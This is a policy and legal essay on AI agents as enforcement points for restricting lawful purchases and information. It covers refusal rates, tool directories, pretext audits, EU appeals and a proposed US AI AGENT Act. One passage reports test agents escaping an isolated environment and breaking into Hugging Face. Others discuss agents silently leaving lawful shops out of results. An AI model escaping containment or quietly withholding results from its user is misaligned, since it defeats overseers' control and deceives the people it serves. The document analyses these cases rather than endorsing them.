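Getting every provider to comply would raise the share of attempts stopped only to 70%, because 30% of users would still get around the refusal. How the agent refuses matters more. If users read "I can't help you buy this", perhaps 60% would open a browser and look there, and the providers that already comply would stop only 32% of attempts. If the agent silently leaves the shop out of its results, perhaps only 10% would notice and look elsewhere. Those providers would then stop 72% of attempts, more than the 70% from universal compliance. The percentages are invented, but the ordering should hold.

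These figures are all shares of attempts made through agents, which remain rare. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, measured 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were agents browsing for a person, or 0.35% after removing other bots. The data come from only a few dozen customers, though their sites span hundreds of domains, and the count leaves out assistants that read pages without running a real browser. But Packer sells a service that detects agents, so he has no commercial reason to understate how common they are.

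If agents made 1% of all purchases of the comic, stopping 56% of their attempts would prevent at most 0.56% of sales. Oteh expects agents to make 10% of US purchases by the next Cyber Monday. If they made that share of the comic's purchases, stopping 56% of their attempts would prevent up to 5.6% of sales. Card networks already reach the shop's online customers whether a person or an agent places the order. A campaign that could write only one letter would do better to write to Visa, as Collective Shout did.

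But payment firms can't help an enforcer who objects to something free. Users don't need a card network to open a video archive like Eyes Up or a page about abortion medication. Agents now mostly find things. Rijo reports that 85% of agent requests in October went to product and search pages, while 1.9% reached checkout. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which 25% of agent sessions reached checkout, but one session can include dozens of requests, so the two figures need not conflict.

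The forecast that agents and tool registries will become the preferred enforcement points is therefore more plausible for information than for shopping. An enforcer who wants to keep people from finding something has to press search engines, hosts, app stores or, increasingly, the companies that provide AI assistants. By the time agents do enough shopping to attract campaigners, these companies may already have years of experience refusing to look up certain information.

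### Agents that nobody else runs

A provider's rules bind only people who use that provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model, connect it to a browser and run the agent on their own computer. No company then receives the user's request or can change the agent overnight. After the Grokster decision, file-sharing software likewise came to run without a company in control of it.

A self-run agent need not be much worse than a commercial one. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Agents have also become much better at using websites. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) cites a test of web tasks on which the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to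 the human score of 78.24%. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can.

Few people seem to take this route yet. In August, Browserbase and Browser Use Cloud, which rent out browsers for developers' own agents, had 2% and 0.7% of the agent traffic that HUMAN saw, both down from July. These services are intermediaries too, so an enforcer could put pressure on them. HUMAN's count probably misses some agents running on home computers, since they look like ordinary visitors. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September carried no verified identity.

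A self-run agent also has trouble buying things. The card networks' safer payment schemes begin with a provider registering its agent, and a hobbyist's agent has no such provider. The hobbyist would have to give the agent a card number, and JPMorgan now tries to stop agents from using card numbers. Open models are therefore a much better way around restrictions for someone who wants to read something than for someone who wants to buy it.

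Tool registries are even weaker enforcement points, because people can still reach a removed tool at its address or through rival directories. Most users won't know where to look, though, so a tool removed from the directory inside ChatGPT would lose users. A campaign might ask for removal despite this weakness, because asking takes little effort and a removal makes a good headline.

### Platforms may shut agents out first

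*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), instead forecasts that "superplatforms" will fight back against agents before they lose their position. Superplatforms are the main gateways through which people reach other services, such as Google for search and Amazon for shopping. They earn money from attention, and Google's advertising revenue was $264 billion in 2024. An agent that goes straight to what its user wants skips the advertisements, and the agent, rather than the platform, learns what the user likes.

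Lin and colleagues consider three ways a platform could respond to AI agents. It can build its own agent, but Amazon's agent, for example, can't book a flight and then order a taxi to meet it. It can charge for or close its API, the channel through which other software connects to it, but an agent that clicks on the page like a person doesn't need the API. The third option is deliberate disruption, such as pop-up windows that confuse an agent or a page that keeps it scrolling pointlessly. Lin and colleagues do not recommend disruption, but they think it may become the rational choice for platforms.

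So far they are right about the order of events. Amazon went to court and the banks shut out agents before there was any documented case of an official or campaign getting an agent provider to refuse a lawful purchase. HUMAN Security's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August, the highest rate the company had recorded. But these customers pay for protection, and most websites do much less. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten automated visitors that the security company DataDome sent to test them. Amazon and the banks have also relied on open blocks, lawsuits and published rules, which are milder than a page designed to trap an agent.

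Marro and Torr also observe that agents can use pages made for people, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think closing a platform will become pointless, because agents will get in anyway and make it easy to move between services. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity supports their view. But a platform can discourage the use of agents without detecting every one. If Amazon closed the accounts of a few customers who used agents, many others would stop using them.

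Platforms are more likely to admit agents through a channel they control, and on their own conditions, than to ban them or give them open access. FBT Gibbons calls this "forced pathway design". A shop might require a particular payment scheme or take orders only from approved partners. The firm notes that Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's agent off its site while developing Buy for Me, its own agent for shopping on other companies' sites.

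In the short run, blocking by platforms keeps agent use low, which gives enforcers less reason to care about agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu 2026) uses an economic model to show why this effect could last. If a platform can exclude an agent at any time, the agent's maker and users have less reason to invest in making it work well there. Later, if platforms protect their advertising by admitting only approved agents, large providers would benefit and agents that people run themselves would be shut out. Enforcers would then have fewer firms to persuade, and their targets would have fewer ways around those firms.

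### Errors that add up

Overblocking could grow even if no enforcer pressed an agent provider, because each new layer adds its own errors. Suppose a lawful order has to pass six independent checks: the provider's filter, the tool directory, the shop's bot detector, an identity check, the card network and the shopper's bank. If each wrongly blocks 2% of lawful orders, the chance that an order passes all six is 0.98^6, or about 89%, so about 11% of lawful orders fail.

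Even if each firm handled 98% of lawful orders correctly, a person who places 50 orders a year through her agent would see five or six of them fail. To bring the combined failure rate down to 2%, each firm's check could wrongly block only about one in 300 lawful orders.

Real checks aren't fully independent. OpenAI keeps some businesses out of its shopping listings because payment networks often restrict them, so the two checks reject many of the same shops. If all six checks made exactly the same mistakes, only 2% of orders would fail, but the failures would always hit the same shops, such as a comic shop that all six wrongly reject.

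A high rate of ordinary failures also makes deliberate ones harder to notice. If an official privately persuaded a provider to block another 1% of lawful orders, the total failure rate would rise from about 11.4% to 12.3%, and a shopper whose order failed would have no reason to suspect anything new. Deliberate blocking is easier to notice with card payments and app stores, because a shop can usually see that its account has closed and a developer can see that her app has gone.

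### What would change the forecast

On present evidence, card networks will remain the preferred way to stop sales for at least the next year or two. Agent providers are the better candidate when the target is information, and tool registries will probably matter as a source of extra pressure. Several observable events would strengthen the case for agents:

- A campaign group addresses an open letter to OpenAI, Meta or Google about what their agents will buy or find, as Collective Shout did to the card companies.
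- A court or regulator that already orders VPN services to block sites, as in Spain, adds agent providers to the order.
- A provider or directory admits, or a court file reveals, that it refused something lawful after an official asked.
- Agents' share of online purchases reaches 5% by Cyber Monday 2027, half of what Oteh predicts.
- Large shops start to accept only agents that appear in a directory such as Visa's.

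Other events would weaken it. Agents might still account for under 1% of purchases at the end of 2027, or self-run agents might grow from a few per cent of traffic to a fifth. An agent provider might publicly refuse an official's demand without consequence, which would make the next demand less frightening. The clearest sign against it would be a dispute about something an agent did, such as buying an illegal weapon, in which campaigners and officials went to the card network and ignored the agent provider.

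If no case comes to light, that would be only limited evidence that none has occurred, because directories need not announce removals and an agent can leave a shop out of its results without notifying anyone. The first sign visible to outsiders might be a steady fall in orders from one provider's agents at shops that sell the same lawful product.

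## Safeguards against pretextual restriction

A shop can see that orders from one provider's agents have fallen without knowing why. The provider may have found a security flaw, given in to a campaign or begun to favour a partner, and it could cite security as the reason in each case. Courts and regulators can't observe motives directly, so they infer them from what a company did and when.

### Four signs of a pretext

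The best evidence of pretext is often a similar case that the company treated differently. Apple's removal of ICEBlock looks more suspect because Apple Maps still shows police locations, but the strength of such a comparison depends on how similar the two cases are.

Timing can also be evidence of a pretext. The US Defense Department's written case against Anthropic, for instance, came after the announcement it was meant to justify. But a real scandal can also lead to angry calls and restrictions in the same week, as happened with Pornhub.

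A restriction is harder to excuse when the company's explanation for it changes. Sitaraman describes an 1880 case in which railway staff had ejected a Black woman from the ladies' car. The railway's lawyers first tried to claim that she had to sit in a segregated car, but the railway had no such rule. They later said she was a "notorious and public courtesan". The judge told the jury that a railway had nothing to do with its passengers' morals if they behaved properly while travelling. Companies sometimes learn more and correct themselves honestly, so it helps to have their first explanation in writing.

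The last sign is a restriction that fits its stated aim poorly. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission examined a pipeline company that accepted only large batches of oil. The company said small batches would contaminate the rest. The Commission noted that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest shipper, and it rejected the company's arguments as pretextual or unpersuasive. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a later example, a redesign of the medical company C.R. Bard's biopsy gun whose only effect was that rivals' needles no longer fitted. Poor fit can also come from haste, since a company in an emergency may block too much.

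These signs are much stronger evidence together. Suppose that 5% of a directory's removals are pretextual, and that each sign appears in 60% of pretextual removals and 20% of honest ones. One sign raises the chance of a pretext from 5% to about 14%, two raise it to 32%, and all four raise it to 81%. This assumes the signs are independent, which they often aren't. A rushed but honest decision can produce both a poor fit and a changing explanation, so the true figures for combined signs would be lower.

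### Auditing a directory

Suppose a directory lists 200 tools that sell adult comics and 200 that sell other books. Over a year, its owner removes 30 of the comics tools and eight of the book tools, citing security each time. The removal rate is 15% for the comics tools and 4% for the book tools, or 3.75 times as high for the comics tools.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because removing 38 of the 400 tools at random would produce one this wide less than once in a thousand tries. The size of the ratio is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 8. If each category had only 25 tools and the owner removed four from the first and one from the second, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about a third of the time. The auditor should also choose the categories before looking at the removals, because comparing enough pairs will turn up a large gap by chance.

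The choice of ratio matters too. The owner kept 85% of the comics tools and 96% of the book tools, a ratio of 0.89. American employment regulators compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups and, as a rule of thumb, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The directory would pass that test, so an auditor should report both figures.

The bigger question is whether the comics tools were less secure. Two very different situations could produce the same 30 and eight removals:

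| Situation | Category | Failed a security scan | Removed after failing | Removed after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security explains the gap | Adult comics | 60 of 200 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 140 |
| | Other books | 16 of 200 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 184 |
| Security doesn't explain it | Adult comics | 16 of 200 | 8 of 16 | 22 of 184 |
| | Other books | 16 of 200 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 184 |

If security explains the gap, the owner removed only insecure tools, half of those in each category. Otherwise, the owner removed 22 comics tools that had passed the scan and needs to explain why.

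Even those 22 removals wouldn't prove a bad motive. Users may have complained about the tools, or the owner may have worried about a card network's rules. The scan could also be unfair if it marks a tool down for linking to adult sites. Equal removal rates wouldn't clear the owner either. The owner could have removed eight tools from each category but chosen the comics tools because a campaign named them. The audit also leaves out every tool the owner rejected before listing it.

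An outsider could run this audit on the official MCP Registry, because a removed server keeps a readable record with the status "deleted". For OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory, an auditor would have to copy the list every day and note what disappeared, without knowing whether the directory's owner or the tool's developer had withdrawn it. The audit works best for choosing which removals to examine more closely, and someone then has to read the owner's records.

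### Notice, reasons and appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act is the fullest precedent for requiring companies to explain their restrictions. Under Article 17, a host that removes or hides a user's material, stops payments or closes an account must tell the user why, including the facts and rule it relied on and whether software made the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they can't use software alone to resolve them.

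Article 21 lets users, and people whose reports a platform rejected, take the dispute to any independent body certified by a national regulator, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A campaign group that failed to get the comic removed could therefore appeal too. The platform pays the costs but doesn't have to follow the decision.

Appeals often succeed. Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could review the material, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules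 on restricted goods and 111 of 229 under rules on nudity and sexual activity. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so these aren't error rates for all removals.

Users who win don't always get their material back. In another 7,378 cases, 72% of its total, the platform didn't supply the material, so the centre decided for the user by default. The centre still lacks consistent data on how many of its decisions platforms carry out, but User Rights, a German body, tracks this. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled the material as User Rights recommended in about 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only 13%. Two of its authors work for User Rights, but User Rights has an interest in looking effective and so has little reason to exaggerate Meta's refusals.

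Platforms' own complaint systems can also get worse. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by the campaign group HateAid in which the share of the group's internal complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

Delay also costs money. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. A shop that sells $1,000 of comics a day through agents would lose $65,000 in sales over a wait that long.

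The appeal centre's main weakness against pretext is that it examines whether a platform followed its own policies. The European Commission found that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in early 2025 to enforce their own terms. If OpenAI's rules bar adult products, the comic shop loses, however the rule came about. A company that applies a valid rule for a hidden purpose would usually win too. The written reason still helps, because a shop needs the original explanation to show that it later changed.

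A tool directory that anyone in the EU can search probably counts as an online platform, as app stores do. An agent that quietly leaves a shop out of an answer is harder to fit under these articles, because nobody may have removed anything the shop had stored there.

Civil-society groups had asked for similar protections earlier. Under the Manila Principles (2015), the law should not require an intermediary to restrict content without a court order, and restrictions should be necessary and proportionate. Under the Santa Clara Principles (2018), companies should publish how much they remove, tell each affected user why and offer a real appeal. Both are voluntary, and Apple, which has endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, still doesn't name the apps it removes at governments' request.

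### Publishing what officials ask for

A company could publish each official request, with the agency's name, the date, the law cited, the target and the company's response. The Lumen database, run by a centre at Harvard University, already holds millions of takedown requests that Google and others have shared, and researchers have used it to study mistaken takedowns.

A public log would be most useful where the law offers little protection. *NRA v. Vullo* and the reputation-risk rule leave officials free to persuade most companies, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost because they could not link an official to a removal. A dated log entry could supply that link.

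The log works only if it covers informal contact, because otherwise an official who wants to avoid publicity will telephone instead of writing. A company that fears the official also has a reason to leave out the call, so a law should require the official's agency to record it too. Two logs, even if incomplete, would be harder to falsify than one. Some requests need temporary secrecy, for instance while the police pursue a fraudster. Delaying publication by a fixed period of, say, 90 days, and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer, would protect most investigations.

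### A duty to serve with listed grounds

Under a duty to serve, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer remove a tool without choosing a permitted ground and supporting it.

Sitaraman finds three groups of permitted grounds for exclusion in American law. The first concerns the service itself, such as unpaid bills, lack of room or a customer who spoils the service for others. The second is harm to other users, society or national security, and the third is public morality. Companies generally could not exclude customers out of personal dislike, because of their politics or religion, or to hurt a competitor. Regulators also controlled prices, because a company that must accept everyone can still exclude a customer by charging an absurd fee. A directory could similarly exclude the comic shop by listing it but ranking it last in every search, so the duty would have to cover ranking as well.

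A list of grounds can also fail, as the history shows. A morality ground could exclude the comic even though it is lawful. After Reconstruction, some Southern states abolished the duty to serve, and others went from allowing segregation to requiring it. Sitaraman doubts that any terms of service or law can withstand a prejudice that dominates a society. A short list that leaves out morality would protect the shop better, though Congress might not pass one.

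Sitaraman also considers how people regain access. A ban can end on a set date, end when the person fixes the problem, or be replaced by limited access with closer monitoring. A directory could relist a repaired tool with fewer permissions for a month, which would do much less harm than a permanent ban when the owner has made a mistake.

Imposing a duty to serve on all 41 directories in Pouryousef and colleagues' census makes little sense. A hobbyist's list of favourite tools isn't a chokepoint, but the directory inside ChatGPT may be. Even there, a company that must justify every removal may vet new tools more strictly, and the comic shop might never get listed.

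### Moving a tool to another registry

Portability would let a developer move a listing, with its verified name and history, to another registry. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) cites two precedents from telephone regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let customers keep their landline numbers when they switched companies, and regulators later extended this right to mobile phones. In the *Carterfone* ruling of 1968, regulators made the telephone monopoly let customers attach other companies' devices. They didn't believe the monopoly's claim that the devices threatened its network.

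Tool listings are already partly portable because publishers release the metadata they submit to the official MCP Registry into the public domain. Reviews, Anthropic's "Verified" label and users' existing connections don't move with the listings.

A telephone number still works after its owner changes networks because every network can call it. But the comic shop gains little from a listing on another registry if ChatGPT doesn't search that registry. Users would therefore also need a right to choose which registries their agents consult. Such rights are hard to enforce, and Goodman points to the EU's trouble in making Meta and Apple open their services to others. Criminals could also move their tools, so registries would have to share their security findings, and each registry could check those findings before copying a removal.

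### When a website may refuse an agent

The safeguards so far mainly protect shops and developers. Pattison and colleagues start with the user whose agent is denied access, and they propose three principles.

Pattison and colleagues take delegation to mean that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. They compare the agent to a browser, which a website doesn't get to choose. One objection is that websites can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, while an agent gains nothing for itself. That is true of the software but less clearly of its provider, which may earn a commission or learn from what the agent sees. However, they treat collecting training data for the provider as a breach of the agent's authority.

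Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the person they act for. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. A shopper's agent could then look at comics without giving the shop her name.

Proportional restriction means that a platform may restrict agents only to address a concrete risk that it can show from incidents or safety tests. The restriction must advance its aim, there must be no milder way to achieve the same result, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. Pattison and colleagues also sort the reasons a platform might give for a restriction. The tests in the last column are one way to apply their list.

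| Reason for refusing agents | Pattison and colleagues' view | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Server load and cost | Legitimate | Would a limit on requests or a fee be enough? |
| Fraud and abuse | Legitimate | Has this type of agent caused incidents or failed tests? |
| Safety, such as agents buying controlled substances | Legitimate | Does the block stop at those goods? |
| Other people's privacy | Legitimate | Does the agent see more than its user could? |
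| Conduct that would be illegal for the user | Legitimate if the block targets that conduct | Can lawful users' agents still get in? |
| Keeping a space for people, such as a support group | Legitimate in exceptional cases | Do the members want it? |
| Keeping users' data locked in | Probably illegitimate | Can users take their data elsewhere? |
| Protecting a competitive position | Probably illegitimate | Does the platform's own agent get in? |
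| Speculation about what agents might do | Probably illegitimate | Is there any evidence at all? |
| Protecting advertising income | Possibly illegitimate | Does the platform also block people who use ad blockers? |

They warn against using security or fraud prevention as a pretext for excluding rival agents. JPMorgan's refusal to let agents move money would probably pass the first part of their test, since it reduces fraud. It would have difficulty passing the second, because the bank could ask customers to approve each transfer.

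The advertising entry is the most debatable. The law lets people block advertisements, but a free site that loses its advertising income may close, and then nobody's agent can use it. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will make tiny payments for what they read. Platforms have told them that one request to an agent may produce 20 times the traffic of a human visitor, so fees for heavy use seem reasonable.

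Their principles mainly concern platforms that block agents. They don't directly cover the case of the shopper whose own provider refuses to buy the comic, although the same proportionality test could apply to that refusal.

### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed putting some of these ideas into law. His office released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026, and he introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The introduced bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee. It has the same title and length (25 pages) as the draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the same main parts: a right to delegate, access on fair terms, duties for agents and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The firm's account shows no change of substance. The detailed terms below come from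 the June draft, Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

The draft covers online services with more than 50 million monthly US customers or subscribers, including shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. Users could appoint an agent to act for them on the same terms they get themselves. The service would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and keep any fees in proportion to its costs and risks. If it connects its own agent, it would have to give rivals equivalent access.

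A service could still refuse an agent for privacy or security reasons, but only through a set procedure:

1. It files its privacy and security standards with the FTC, which publishes them.
2. When it refuses an agent under those standards, it sends the FTC a report and tells the agent's provider why. The report becomes public, without personal or sensitive business information.
3. The provider gets time to fix the problem. The draft puts this at 14 days, in brackets, which marks a figure still open to change. The service may keep the agent out in the meantime.
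4. The provider may appeal to the FTC, which may order access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information that the service submitted.

The public reports would make an audit like the one above possible for refused agents. The appeal is weaker, because a service that documents a pretext well could pass a test based on its own evidence. The draft is stronger on changes to the interface, because it forbids those that have the purpose "or substantial effect" of unreasonably denying access, so the FTC wouldn't have to prove a motive.

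For the comic shopper, the most useful part may be the agent's duties to its user. An agent may not manage her purchases in a way that conflicts with her directions or reasonable expectations, and no terms of service can waive this. She could argue that an agent breaks this duty if it silently skips a lawful shop. The provider would answer that it never promised to search every shop. The agent must also keep records of its actions and show them to her on request, but those records might not list the shops it ignored.

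### Whether the FTC's register becomes a chokepoint

Agents could use these interfaces only if their providers had registered with the FTC. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the aim is to stop malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and cites the quiz app that Cambridge Analytica used to collect Facebook users' data. The office's announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), calls the result an "FTC registry for trusted AI agents".

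A register lets whoever controls it pressure every provider at once. Because Meta and OpenAI send most agent requests, removing those two companies from the register could cut off most agents from the largest services. The agency is also less independent than it was. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the commissioners, and she thinks the registration requirement may assume the agency is more independent than it is.

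The draft's wording adds to the risk. One clause lets the FTC remove a provider that has broken its duties, possibly after a single breach, although Warner's office refers to repeat violations in its explanation. Those duties include avoiding any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, so a commission that disapproved of erotica could claim that buying it harms people. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so hobbyists who had escaped every company's rules would have to register with the government.

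Supporters can fairly reply that Amazon, the banks and the card networks already decide which agents get access, often without publishing reasons, whereas a provider could challenge an FTC decision in court. The draft also lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, so registration could be quick. Independent certification bodies, which no single provider or platform could control, could vouch for agents.

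But the register would not replace the private gatekeepers, because a platform could still refuse a registered agent on security grounds. The bill could even remove a route that agents have now. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser, which is how Perplexity's agent reached Amazon. If courts read the bill as making the register the only way for agents to get access, Perplexity could lose what it won in August.

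The objection therefore seems sound against this version of the register, but not against every register. Congress could treat a provider as registered if the FTC missed its 180-day deadline for evaluating it, exempt people who run their own agents, and require court approval before a removal takes effect, except in emergencies.

### The objection from fraud prevention

Security teams have a serious objection to all these safeguards: a fraudster who learns which check caught him can avoid it next time, and a malicious tool can do great damage during a notice period. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. The firm asks how far compulsory access would give attackers more ways in.

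Most of the safeguards can allow for this. A directory can remove a suspicious tool first and explain afterwards, and it can name the rule without revealing the test. An independent reviewer can see evidence withheld from the developer. The Digital Services Act already exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons, and lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. Banks that must keep suspicious-activity reports secret could show them to a regulator instead of the customer. Registration would do little against agents that escape from their own provider, though the FTC and the platforms could identify the company responsible.

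It is harder to settle who should pay for an agent's mistakes. If someone tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it chooses one that costs far more than she expected, the draft bill doesn't determine whether she, the hotel, the platform or the provider pays. It only requires the FTC to set up a working group on fraud, misuse and mistakes. Until Congress decides who pays, a platform that has to admit agents but may also have to pay for their errors has a legitimate reason to resist.

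### The right to curate

A company could also argue that the Constitution protects its choice of what to list. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts and required them to explain removals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might cover. But Justice Kagan reasoned in the majority opinion that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere just because it wants a different balance of views.

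A directory owner could claim the same right to leave out erotic comics. The argument is strong when staff choose the list by hand. The right that lets OpenAI refuse the comic shop also protects users, because it would help the company resist an official who demanded that it drop a news service.

The argument that a directory is its operator's own speech is weaker when the directory accepts nearly everyone. Anthropic says it runs a level playing field, which makes it hard for the company to present its directory as its own message. Justice Kagan named services that might need a different analysis, including a payment app and customer reviews on an online marketplace. An agent's written answer about comics is close to speech, whereas an agent that places an order looks more like a delivery service.

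Some safeguards, such as portability and a user's choice of registry, barely affect an owner's right to curate, because every owner can still choose what to list. Goodman thinks the AI AGENT Act's focus on commerce avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments but leaves platforms free to favour their own communications.

A duty to give reasons is less certain to survive a court challenge. Courts ask whether a disclosure rule is so burdensome that it discourages speech, and a federal appeals court found Florida's demand for a detailed explanation of every removal too burdensome for platforms that remove huge numbers of posts. The burden would be lighter for a directory that removes 38 tools in a year, which could write the explanations in a few days.
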